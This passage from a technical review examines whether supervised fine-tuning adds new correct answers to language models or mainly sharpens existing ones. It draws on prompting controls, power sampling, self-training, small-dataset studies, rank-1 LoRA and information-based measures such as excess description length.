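SFT teaches new correct answers when the model is unsure and the right answer is not among its candidates, so training has to add it. The evidence for this is strong for trained facts, since models learned Unknown facts and even the locations of random identifiers. It is much weaker for held-out questions, where cross-entropy taught one of four models to read the puzzles and gains in low-resource languages were small. On the puzzles, $-p$ failed more clearly than cross-entropy succeeded.

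The evidence is weakest for cases where the model is confident and wrong. Cross-entropy makes large updates against these errors, but Xue and colleagues found that confident factual errors often survive SFT, and the forgetting in the EAFT experiments suggests that training against them can damage other abilities. On the clean OpenBookQA data, cross-entropy cut Qwen2.5-7B's error rate from 19% to 9%, while the $-p$ loss cut it to 14%. The $-p$ loss probably left some mistakes in place because it makes only weak updates on unlikely answers, although nobody measured how confident the model had been in those mistakes. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that EAFT would also preserve confident errors and is unsuitable for correcting outdated facts.

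Few of these studies check whether the model or the training example is right when the two conflict. A model can reject a typing error and a correct answer with equal confidence, and a loss based only on its probabilities then treats both the same way. Telling them apart requires checking the training examples.

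## How much can be gained without supplying new answers

A model trained with a different loss still trains on other people's answers, so a stricter control is to remove those answers. If SFT raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, and a method that supplies no outside answers also takes the same base model to 60%, then a gain of that size can be achieved without them. Researchers have tried this by prompting the base model, changing how they sample from it, and training it on its own output.

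### Prompting instead of training

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) put the same prompt of about 1,000 tokens before every question. The prompt contained general instructions for an assistant and three example exchanges, written in a polite and orderly style. Language models then scored the responses to 1,000 test instructions from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

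With this prompt, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its official SFT version. Llama-2-70B scored 4.74, and its version trained with SFT and reinforcement learning scored 4.67. Llama-2-7B scored 2.90 with a bare question template and 4.33 with this prompt, slightly below the 4.47 of its tuned version. But only one of the six qualities was factual accuracy. Lin and colleagues also found that open models were weak at coding and maths, and wrote that these tasks might still need fine-tuning.

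Lin and colleagues also compared the models token by token. They had the tuned version of Llama-2-7B write responses and checked how the base model ranked each token it chose. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the other tokens were stylistic, such as "However" or "Thank". They took this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

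However, the base model was given the tuned model's preceding text at every step. In a 200-token response, the remaining 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and a different choice at any of them could have changed the rest of the base model's own response.

Two models can have the same top choice for almost every token and still differ greatly in how many problems they solve. In a later experiment, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used its RLVR-trained version's top choice wherever the two models' top choices differed. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the RLVR version, yet accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to that version's own 19.3%.

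Some of that gain needed hardly any information. The RLVR version usually began its responses with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with the same word raised its accuracy to 13.2%, an increase of about a third of the full gain.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested the three-example prompt on more models with MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a language model scores from 1 to 10. For all nine base models, the official tuned version had a higher average score than the base model with the prompt. Llama-3-70B scored 7.7 on first turns with the prompt and 9.0 after tuning, but on second turns it scored 5.1 with the prompt and 8.5 after tuning. Part of the second-turn gap came from the prompt showing only single-turn conversations. Extending its examples to two turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's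 second-turn score from 5.3 to 6.4, still well below the tuned version's 7.7.

Official tuned models were trained on far more than three examples, so Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and SFT using the same examples. With Mistral-7B, the two methods scored almost the same on first turns with up to 50 examples. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples, and SFT needed at least 2,000 to catch up. Prompting stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, while SFT kept improving with more and did much better on second turns.

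The examples seem to have mainly shown the model how to write an answer. When Zhao and colleagues removed the questions from the three-example prompt, leaving only the answers, Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score fell only from 6.95 to 6.83. Mistral-7B scored 6.61 even without examples, compared with 7.00 with them, as long as it used greedy decoding, which is itself a way of sharpening.

### Raising probabilities to a power

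Power sampling is a more careful way of sharpening without training. It raises the probability of every complete answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}.$$

Suppose a correct answer has probability 0.4 and two wrong ones have 0.3 each. At power 4, the correct answer rises to

$$\frac{0.4^4}{0.4^4 + 0.3^4 + 0.3^4} \approx 0.61.$$

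If the correct answer instead has probability 0.3 and the wrong ones have 0.4 and 0.3, the same calculation lowers the correct answer's probability to about 0.19. Like other sharpening, power sampling helps only where the model's most probable answer is correct.

Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it sharpens each token's probabilities without regard to what follows. Suppose both wrong answers in the first case begin with the same word and the correct one begins with another, so the opening words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Raising those to the fourth power makes the model choose the wrong opening 84% of the time, so the correct answer's probability falls to 0.16 instead of rising to 0.61. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, point out that power sampling favours openings with a few likely continuations over those with many unlikely ones.

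Karan and Du approximate the power distribution because there are too many possible answers to add up their probabilities. Their program repeatedly rewrites a draft from a random point onward and tends to keep versions to which the base model assigns higher probability. Projection sampling, described earlier, works the same way but shows the model an expert solution. On MATH500, Karan and Du's method generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

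Karan and Du compared it at power 4 with GRPO on the MATH training questions. The other tests are HumanEval, which consists of programming problems, and GPQA, which has multiple-choice science questions:

| Base model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| | Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| | Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
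| | GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| | Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| | Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| | GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

Power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on MATH500 and did better on HumanEval, for which GRPO had not trained the models. Low temperature alone accounted for most of the gain on MATH500, 19 of the 25 points with the first model and 13 of the 21 with the second. At large $k$, the pass@k of power sampling converged with the base model's, as expected from a method that only reweights existing answers.

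The results were much weaker when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-4B-Base. On MATH500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RLVR reached 84.4%. The gain may have been smaller partly because their baseline, ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, was already partly sharpened. On AIME 2024 and 2025, power sampling did no better overall than taking the most probable token at each step, and it remained 9 to 14 points behind RLVR.

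The approximation may partly explain the failure on AIME. On these long solutions, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and more of them ended in repetition. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, argue that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few points where the model's uncertainty is high, so restarting from random positions wastes most of the effort. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes another sampler for the same distribution, which is 7 to 40 times faster and matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 comparisons.

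### Sharpening answers separately from reasoning

Power sampling can also favour the wrong answer when the model gives the right one a higher total probability. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three lines of reasoning, each with a probability of 0.2, lead to answer A, and one with a probability of 0.4 leads to answer B. A's total probability is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. Squaring the probability of each complete solution gives A a weight of 0.12 and B a weight of 0.16, so B becomes more likely. Adding up the probabilities for each answer before squaring gives A a weight of 0.36 and B a weight of 0.16, which raises A's share to 69%.

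The method therefore applies two separate powers. It samples 16 lines of reasoning with very mild sharpening, averages the probability of each candidate answer over all 16, and strongly sharpens that average. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy on MATH500 was 85.5%, compared with 71.7% for ordinary sampling and 75.5% for Power-SMC. On AIME 2024 and 2025, it was 77.2%, compared with 55.6% for ordinary sampling and 47.2% for Power-SMC.

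A breakdown of the AIME result shows where the improvement came from. "Average accuracy" is the expected score of the answer the method returns, and the last column is the share of problems with a correct answer among 32 candidates:

| Sharpening | Average accuracy | Correct answer among 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 82.8% |
| Answers only | 76.9% | 82.8% |
| Reasoning only | 71.8% | 78.3% |
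| Both | 74.6% | 78.3% |
| Both, with the reasoning in eight separate groups | 76.8% | 81.7% |

Even with no sharpening, the procedure scored 11 points above ordinary sampling, probably because it cuts off overlong reasoning and makes the model state an answer. Sharpening the answers alone added another 10 points without changing the set of available answers. Sharpening the reasoning raised average accuracy but removed the only correct candidates for some problems. The best combination of the two did no better than sharpening the answers alone.

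These models had already been through SFT or reinforcement learning, so the experiment measures how much sharpening was still possible after training. Wang and colleagues also used different powers for each model and test, which may have inflated the results.

### Training on the model's favourite answers

Power sampling repeats its extra computation for every question, whereas self-training is meant to do it once and store the result in the model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study a simple version without a checker. For each training question, they sample $N$ answers from the model and keep the one to which the model gives the highest probability. They then run SFT on the answers they kept.

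Huang and colleagues explain how a model can improve without information from outside. Scoring a long answer is easy, but finding the most probable one among all possible answers can be extremely hard, so sampling may rarely produce the answer the model ranks first. They call this hidden knowledge, and they use "the sharpening mechanism" for the case in which the answers a model is most certain of are also its best.

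Their guarantee depends on how often the model already produces its favourite answer $y^*(x)$. They measure this with a coverage coefficient, averaged over questions:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right].$$

If the model's favourite answer has a probability of 0.01 on every question, $C$ is 100. A few questions where the favourite has a very low probability can dominate the average. For example, if the favourite has a probability of 0.5 on 99 questions and 0.0001 on one, $C$ is about 102. Unlike pass@k, this kind of coverage concerns the model's favourite answer, not the correct one.

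With enough training questions, the fine-tuned model gives its old favourite with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, provided that the number of samples per question is about

$$N \approx \frac{C\,\log(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $C = 100$, raising the probability of the model's most probable response to one half on 90% of questions takes about 1,400 samples per question, ignoring a constant factor. Above one half, choosing the most probable token at each step always produces that response, so further sharpening is unnecessary.

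Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a total number of samples that grows almost in proportion to $C$. Reinforcement learning that explores can avoid this, but only under extra assumptions. For long solutions, $C$ can be very large. If every favourite had 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each, as in the earlier example, $C$ would be nearly 38,000. Huang and colleagues offer a looser version of the theorem that accepts answers almost as probable as the favourite.

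The guarantee depends on the same two assumptions as the earlier coverage theorem, an exact model and a best fit. More importantly, it concerns the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong. If a wrong answer has probability 0.4 and the correct one 0.3, perfect self-training would eliminate the correct answer.

Huang and colleagues tested how often a model's most probable answer is correct, using seven models, all already instruction-tuned, and six tasks. Choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers beat taking the most probable token at each step in only 24 of the 42 model-task combinations. One problem was that short answers tend to have higher probabilities, so this method could select answers with too little reasoning. Choosing the most common final answer among the 50 did better in 40 of the 42. This fits the finding that sharpening final answers is safer than sharpening whole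 solutions.

They then ran the SFT step in four of the more promising combinations. Accuracy rose in all four, by 2% to 19% relative to the original model's token-by-token choice. However, they appear to have measured accuracy on the same questions that supplied the training data, and they reported the best point in each run. The experiment shows that a model can store the result of sharpening, but not that the improvement carries over to held-out questions.

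### Training on the model's own correct answers

Kim and colleagues tested held-out questions in the self-training experiment mentioned earlier. From the base model's 256 attempts at each MATH training question, they kept up to eight correct solutions and fine-tuned the model on them. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model on correct solutions from its RLVR-trained version. These are the accuracies on the 500 held-out questions:

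| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.6% | 54.9% |
| SFT on its own correct solutions | 63.4% | 58.7% |
| SFT on the RLVR version's correct solutions | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| The RLVR version itself | 74.8% | 63.6% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained less than a point from training on its own solutions and almost 12 points from training on solutions from its RLVR-trained version. With the larger model, both kinds of solution raised accuracy on the training questions to 73.6%, so the model learned them equally well. But its own solutions helped less on new questions. Kim and colleagues conclude that RLVR produces solutions of a quality absent from the base model's output.

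The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated for the smaller model. Its RLVR version generated solutions under a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a set format, while the base model was given only the question. The solutions could have taught a better format as well as better reasoning. Both versions of the larger model used the same prompt, and the gap between the two kinds of training was about 6 points, compared with 11 for the smaller model.

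RLVR uses no example answers either, so the base model could gain 12 points without outside solutions. One round of filtering the base model's samples was a poor way to get that gain. Unlike filtering once, RLVR keeps sampling from the model as it improves and also trains against wrong answers.

An even simpler control, which needed no training or checker, took the most common final answer among the base model's 256 samples. It scored 72.0% on the test for the smaller model and 76.5% for the larger. The smaller model's score nearly equals its single-try accuracy after SFT on the RLVR solutions, and the larger model's score is 12 points above its own accuracy after that training. RLVR left pass@256 on the test almost unchanged, at about 97% for the smaller model and 96% for the larger. On MATH, then, these models could already produce most of the right answers, and training on better solutions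 mainly made those answers more frequent.

### What a matching score leaves open

A successful control sets a lower limit on how much can be gained without outside answers. If SFT gains 20 points and a control gains 15, at least 15 points were available without outside answers. SFT may still have added more than 5 points of new correct answers if the two methods improved on different questions.

Suppose a base model always solves 40 of 100 questions, solves another 30 half the time, and never solves the last 30. Its expected score is 55. A control that makes the model always solve the middle group raises the score to 70 through sharpening alone. SFT that leaves the middle group unchanged but teaches the model to always solve 15 of the last group also raises the score to 70, entirely through new correct answers.

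Real models show smaller versions of this. With eight samples per question, Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling solved 400 of the MATH500 questions, including two that ordinary sampling missed, although ordinary sampling solved 408 in total. They also compared their token-by-token combination of the base and RLVR models with a method that took each whole response from one model or the other, in proportions chosen to give the same single-try accuracy. With 256 tries per problem, the token-by-token combination solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.5% for the whole-response method.

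When a control fails to match the gain from training, the result is harder to interpret, because a better control might succeed. Power sampling gave no consistent improvement on AIME, although a single opening word recovered a third of the RLVR gain. Failure is conclusive only when the base model cannot contain the answer, as with the random identifiers in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, where no control could do better than chance.

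For reasoning, the most useful experiment would apply SFT and a strong control to the same base model, draw many samples per question from each, and compare the results question by question. The studies of power sampling by Karan and Du and by Zhang and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning, so their results are only indirect evidence about SFT.

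## How few examples, parameters or bits are enough

The controls above give the model no outside answers. Other researchers do supply outside answers, but they train on very few examples, change very few parameters, or count the bits that training adds. They argue that a small change cannot add a large ability, so if a small change brings a large gain, the model probably had the ability already.

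The argument is sound for unrelated facts. If each answer is one of 1,024 equally likely towns, it takes 10 bits to specify, so a 1,000-bit change can supply at most about 100 such answers. Reasoning is harder to judge, because a model can use one short rule to answer any number of questions.

### A thousand worked solutions

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 examples to teach a model, LIMA, to respond to general requests. Two studies from early 2025 tried equally small datasets on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is instruction-tuned and not a base model.

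Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, selected 817 problems from tens of millions. They discarded those that a smaller maths model solved within a few attempts, then kept only those that even strong reasoning models such as R1 often failed. They paired each problem with a correct solution that explained its steps in detail and checked them often. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, chose 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 for their quality, difficulty and variety. A Gemini reasoning model from Google wrote the solutions.

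| Study | Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% |
| | LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% | 66.7% |
| | OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% | 42.9% |
| | NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% | 25.8% |
| s1 | None | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| | s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |

The two groups report different AIME scores for the same starting model, probably because they sampled differently. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 answers per problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues took one greedy answer to each of the 30 problems, so their gain from 26.7% to 50.0% is seven problems. They then reached 56.7% without further training by removing the end marker when the model was about to end its reasoning and inserting "Wait" instead.

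Larger datasets did not always give better results. Training on NuminaMath made the model worse than it had been before, and Muennighoff and colleagues found no substantial gain from using all 59,000 examples instead of their 1,000. But in the same comparison, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled on 800,000 solutions from R1 scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. R1 was also a better teacher than the Gemini model used for s1, scoring 79.8% on that test against Gemini's 60.0%. The s1 model scored almost as high as its teacher.

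Ye and colleagues conclude that a few well-made demonstrations can bring out complex reasoning if pretraining has covered the subject thoroughly. As evidence, they fine-tuned an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500, less than the newer model scored before this training. Pretraining clearly matters a great deal, but this comparison cannot show whether a better-pretrained model does well because it could already produce the solutions or because it learns more from each example.

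### What the examples supplied

A grading model judged only 53.6% of the s1 solutions correct, so the examples cannot have worked mainly by supplying correct answers. Much of the gain must come from how the solutions proceed, as with the arithmetic game that raised AIME scores in Ren and colleagues' experiments.

The choice of examples still mattered. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 examples at random, or only for length or variety, scores on AIME 2024 were about 30% lower on average. If the model needed only to see that long reasoning was wanted, random examples should have done nearly as well. However, the test has just 30 problems, with one answer each, so the scores are noisy. Ye and colleagues kept 500 problems fixed and varied the quality of the solutions, and the best solutions gave a score about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 than the worst.

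Neither study shows how often the starting model could already solve the test problems. Ye and colleagues measured only single-try accuracy. Muennighoff and colleagues drew 64 answers per question from the starting model but took a majority vote, which scored below the fine-tuned model. A vote misses a correct answer that appears in 5 of 64 samples, so it is a poor measure of which problems the model can sometimes solve. The starting model had also got most of their training questions wrong. A filter removed every question that this model or its 7-billion-parameter version answered correctly, and only 384 of the final 1,000 questions had skipped the filter. The filter makes it more likely that the examples contained something the model could not do reliably, although a failed attempt does not show that the model's success rate was near zero.

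A thousand examples can also contain a lot of information. A later version of the s1 dataset, with solutions by R1, has roughly 10 million tokens. If a model needed an average of half a bit to encode each token, an invented but modest figure, the text would contain 5 million bits. Most of those bits would describe wording, but a general method of solving problems could fit in a tiny fraction of them.

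*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that fine-tuning on as few as 29 solutions from R1 was enough for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct to recover substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, even though their validation loss improved. They evidently got better at predicting R1's text but not at solving problems.

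The study suggests that larger models may already have general reasoning in partly latent form. Small models do not seem to be held back by too few examples, since 20,000 did little for the 1.7-billion-parameter model that Ren and colleagues trained. But the comparison does not rule out that large models simply generalise further from each example, possibly because they have more parameters to train. The study tested the parameter explanation by fine-tuning the large model with a number of trainable parameters equal to only 0.03% of the model's total, and the model still improved substantially.

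### Changing very few parameters

That test used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original network and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. In the smallest version, called rank 1, the correction is the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers, while rank-1 LoRA adjusts only 10,000.

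Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, applied such corrections to every layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trained them for five passes over the s1 questions with R1's solutions:

| Test | Before | Rank-1 | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
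| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The last column is the small correction's gain divided by the gain from full fine-tuning. On AIME, the two methods' scores differed by three problems.

Even 0.03% of 32 billion parameters is nearly 10 million. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) found in controlled experiments that language models store at most about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If that limit also applies to an added correction, this one could hold almost 20 million bits, or about 2.4 MB, which is four times the invented estimate for the whole training text. The experiment therefore shows that the change can be simple in form, but not that it contains little information.

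Each correction is rank 1, so it produces a single number at each token and is fairly easy to inspect. Ward and colleagues found one that responded consistently to the word "Wait" and another that responded to single-letter variables and exponents. The corrections were more active than ordinary neurons on mathematical symbols, on text that states an answer and on words that organise an argument. This is consistent with a change in how the model works through a problem, but it shows only when the corrections are active, not what they contribute. Attempts to steer the model with them were inconclusive.

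*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) cut the number of trained parameters much further. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands.

The capacity argument is strong here because 100 parameters, at 16 bits each, hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, about two sentences of plain text. That is too little to hold a collection of facts or methods, so nearly everything behind the first half of the gain must have come from the pretrained model. It is less certain what the model already had. Part of such a gap usually comes from answers in the wrong form, which very little information can correct, as the single opening word did in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Recovering most of the remaining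 gap took at least ten times as many parameters, so it may have depended on a different kind of learning.

### Counting the bits that training adds

The number of examples or parameters sets only an upper limit on how much information a model takes in during fine-tuning. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the actual amount.

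Imagine a sender and a receiver with identical copies of a model. Both have the training questions, but only the sender has the answers. The sender encodes the first answer using the model's own probabilities, which takes $-\log_2 p$ bits if the model gives that answer probability $p$. Both then train their copies on this answer and move on to the next. A model that learns quickly soon needs few bits per answer. The excess description length, or EDL, is the total for all $n$ training answers minus what the final model would need for $n$ new ones:

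$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}.$$

Here $p_{i-1}$ is the probability the model assigns before it trains on example $i$, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss on new examples, in bits. The subtraction removes whatever remains unpredictable after training, leaving the information that the model absorbed and can use on new questions.

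As an invented example, take eight questions with four options each. Models A and B both start by guessing, so the first answer costs each of them 2 bits. Model C trains on random answers:

| Model | Bits for each training answer | Total | Eight new answers | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 0.3, then 0.1 six times | 2.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| B | 2.0, 2.0, 1.8, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 8.0 |
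| C | 2.0 eight times | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 |

Models A and B both end up much better than chance, giving a typical right answer probabilities of about 0.93 and 0.81, respectively. A made most of its improvement after one example, while B improved a little with each. Model C may memorise its training answers, but that doesn't help it answer new questions, so its EDL is zero.

The difference between A and B also appears when the amount of data varies. Suppose that training stops after some number of examples, and that the loss on new questions at that point equals the cost of the next training answer. The EDL per example is then:

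| Training examples | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

Donoway and colleagues treat the falling pattern as a sign of elicitation and an initial rise as a sign of teaching. They suggest the rise occurs when a task has many separate parts and the model must see all of them before it can generalise. If a task has 100 equally common parts, it takes about 519 randomly drawn examples on average to see every part. Until then, each new example makes the earlier ones more useful.

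### An experiment with known prior knowledge

*Bits That Count* (2026) applied the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It tested TinyStories-1B and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching for comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of a model's best score.

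On an ordinary task, nobody knows for certain what the model could do beforehand, so a falling curve alone would not prove much. Donoway and colleagues therefore ran a test in which they controlled the model's prior knowledge. They first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then measured how much information it needed for the target task. They report that this preparation turned the rising pattern into the falling one and cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the measure responds to what the model already has, and the studies of small datasets lack this kind of control. Randomly permuting the answers also brought the EDL close to zero, as the theory predicts.

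The same measure predicts when a small correction such as LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. In tasks with the teaching pattern, performance dropped once the correction had to hold more than about 1 bit per parameter, the same order of magnitude as the 2-bit limit that Allen-Zhu and Li found for stored facts. In elicitation tasks, performance dropped at only 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter.

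New correct answers are easy to overlook in EDL because it averages over questions according to how common they are. If training lowers the loss by 10 bits on each of the 1% of questions that the model used to fail, the average loss on new questions falls by only 0.1 bits. EDL also counts what the model learns about the format of an answer. Models usually learn the format first, so EDL per example can fall early in training even when later training teaches more than format. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself. EDL also depends on the training settings, because a different learning rate changes both how fast the model learns and its final loss.

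### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the information in a change without assuming that it comes from fine-tuning. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at score $\delta$, given a model with parameters $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program $P$ that uses the model to reach that score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{length}(P) : \mathrm{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}.$$

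The program may contain a prompt, training examples with instructions to fine-tune on them, or the numbers for a LoRA correction. Its length excludes the model and standard software libraries. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. No method can find the shortest program in general, so all the figures are upper limits on its length.

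Text in the program takes up little space if the model assigns it a high probability. A worked example of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, compresses to about 64 bits, because the program only has to contain the information that the model's predictions don't already supply.

The programs that produced large gains were very short. On GSM8K, the pretrained models initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6%, and a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest one, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. In translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. Much of each program is the Python script that runs the model. The scripts for the prompting methods take up 3,704 bits, so if the best short programs used prompting, the prompts added only about 650 bits for maths and 290 for translation.

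Instruction following, the kind of task that inspired the hypothesis, needed larger programs. On IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, the models reached their best scores only with programs of a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 MB. Reaching the best score generally takes far more information than making the first large gain, so this figure isn't directly comparable with those for a first gain. In maths, for example, Olmo3-32B gained only another 6 points when the program grew from 545 bytes to 151 kB.

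The best programs came from prompts at the shortest lengths, fine-tuning on a few examples at middle lengths, and LoRA corrections at the longest. Supporters of the hypothesis had cited few examples, few parameters and clever prompts as three kinds of evidence, and this result places all three on the same curve of performance against program length.

### Before and after post-training

The same method shows how the information needed changes as a model is trained. For randomly initialised versions of Olmo3-7B, no program scored above 1.1% on GSM8K. The best program for the pretrained version scored 67.6% and took about 5 million bits, or 625 kB. The best IFEval score took 25 million bits. After post-training (SFT and the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant), programs longer than 10,000 bits made hardly any difference.

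The most extreme case was the pretrained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, whose GSM8K score levelled off only when the program reached 6.2 GB. That is about the size of all its parameters at 16 bits each, so the program was probably the entire fine-tuned model. A program that contained the training data and repeated the fine-tuning should be much shorter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate the data at about 30 million bits, or 4 MB, so the true complexity is probably nearer to megabytes than gigabytes.

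Post-training puts information into the parameters that a program no longer has to supply afterwards, so the later drop does not show that post-training only uncovers what was there. The post-training data for both models included the training examples for GSM8K and IFEval. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, higher than any of the programs had reached from the pretrained model. Program length cannot show whether that gain came from greater reliability or new correct answers.

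### Objections to the hypothesis

Some critics, including Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, concluded that the hypothesis is incomplete because performance on many tasks keeps improving with more fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a model can contain most of the information needed for a good score and still need much more for an excellent one. Their definition therefore includes the target score.

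The reply is fair, but it weakens the hypothesis to a claim about how quickly the first gains come. As they acknowledge, there is then no fixed point at which a task stops being superficial. The objection is also incomplete, because a score can keep rising without any new correct answers. In the AIME experiment by Sun and colleagues, for instance, extra solutions eventually raised average accuracy but not the share of problems solved at least once.

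In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from training only its output layer, which converts the network's final internal state into a score for each token. Reasoning tasks such as GSM8K needed more than that, so they concluded that fine-tuning for reasoning is not superficial.

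Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training the output layer of Olmo3-7B gave neither short programs nor high accuracy, and they see no reason to limit "superficial" to changes in one layer. An output layer with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 4,000 numbers per token also has 400 million parameters, about 40 times as many as the rank-1 correction that recovered most of the gain in reasoning. The result is therefore better evidence about where a change has to happen than about how much information it contains. Longer reasoning apparently requires a change in what the model's earlier layers compute, and that change can be simple.

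The size of an update can also overstate how much a model learned from fine-tuning. In *BitDelta*, Liu and colleagues (2024) compressed the difference between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model to about 1 bit per parameter and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. For SmolLM3, that would be 3 billion bits, a hundred times as many as in the largest fine-tuning dataset that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used. A model cannot learn more from a dataset than the dataset contains, so the dataset's size is a better upper limit on what the model learned.

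### When a few bits bring new answers

Suppose a base model applies the wrong method to a kind of open-ended problem and has a 1/1,024 chance of answering correctly. One worked example switches it to the right method, after which it is almost always correct. Encoding the first answer takes 10 bits and later ones almost none, so the EDL per example falls steadily, as in model A. By that measure, the ability was latent. But before training, a researcher who drew 256 samples per problem would have found no correct answer for about 78% of these problems, so by the definition used here, most of the answers after training are new.

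This is possible because the same change applies to every question. The $-\log Z$ calculation would give 10,000 bits for 1,000 unrelated facts at the same odds, but 10 bits might be enough for 1,000 answers that share a rule.

Donoway and colleagues analyse how a single example can have such a large effect. If a learner considers 1,024 rules equally plausible and the example fits only one, the example removes 10 bits of uncertainty about the rule. They add that even a yes-or-no answer can supply this much, which is true only if the answer is very surprising. If only one of the 1,024 rules predicted the answer, the learner gave it a probability of 1/1,024, so it takes 10 bits to encode. Averaged over the probabilities the learner gives each answer, a yes-or-no question supplies at most 1 bit. A worked solution of several thousand tokens can easily contain 10 useful bits, so it is not surprising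 that 29 such solutions could be enough.

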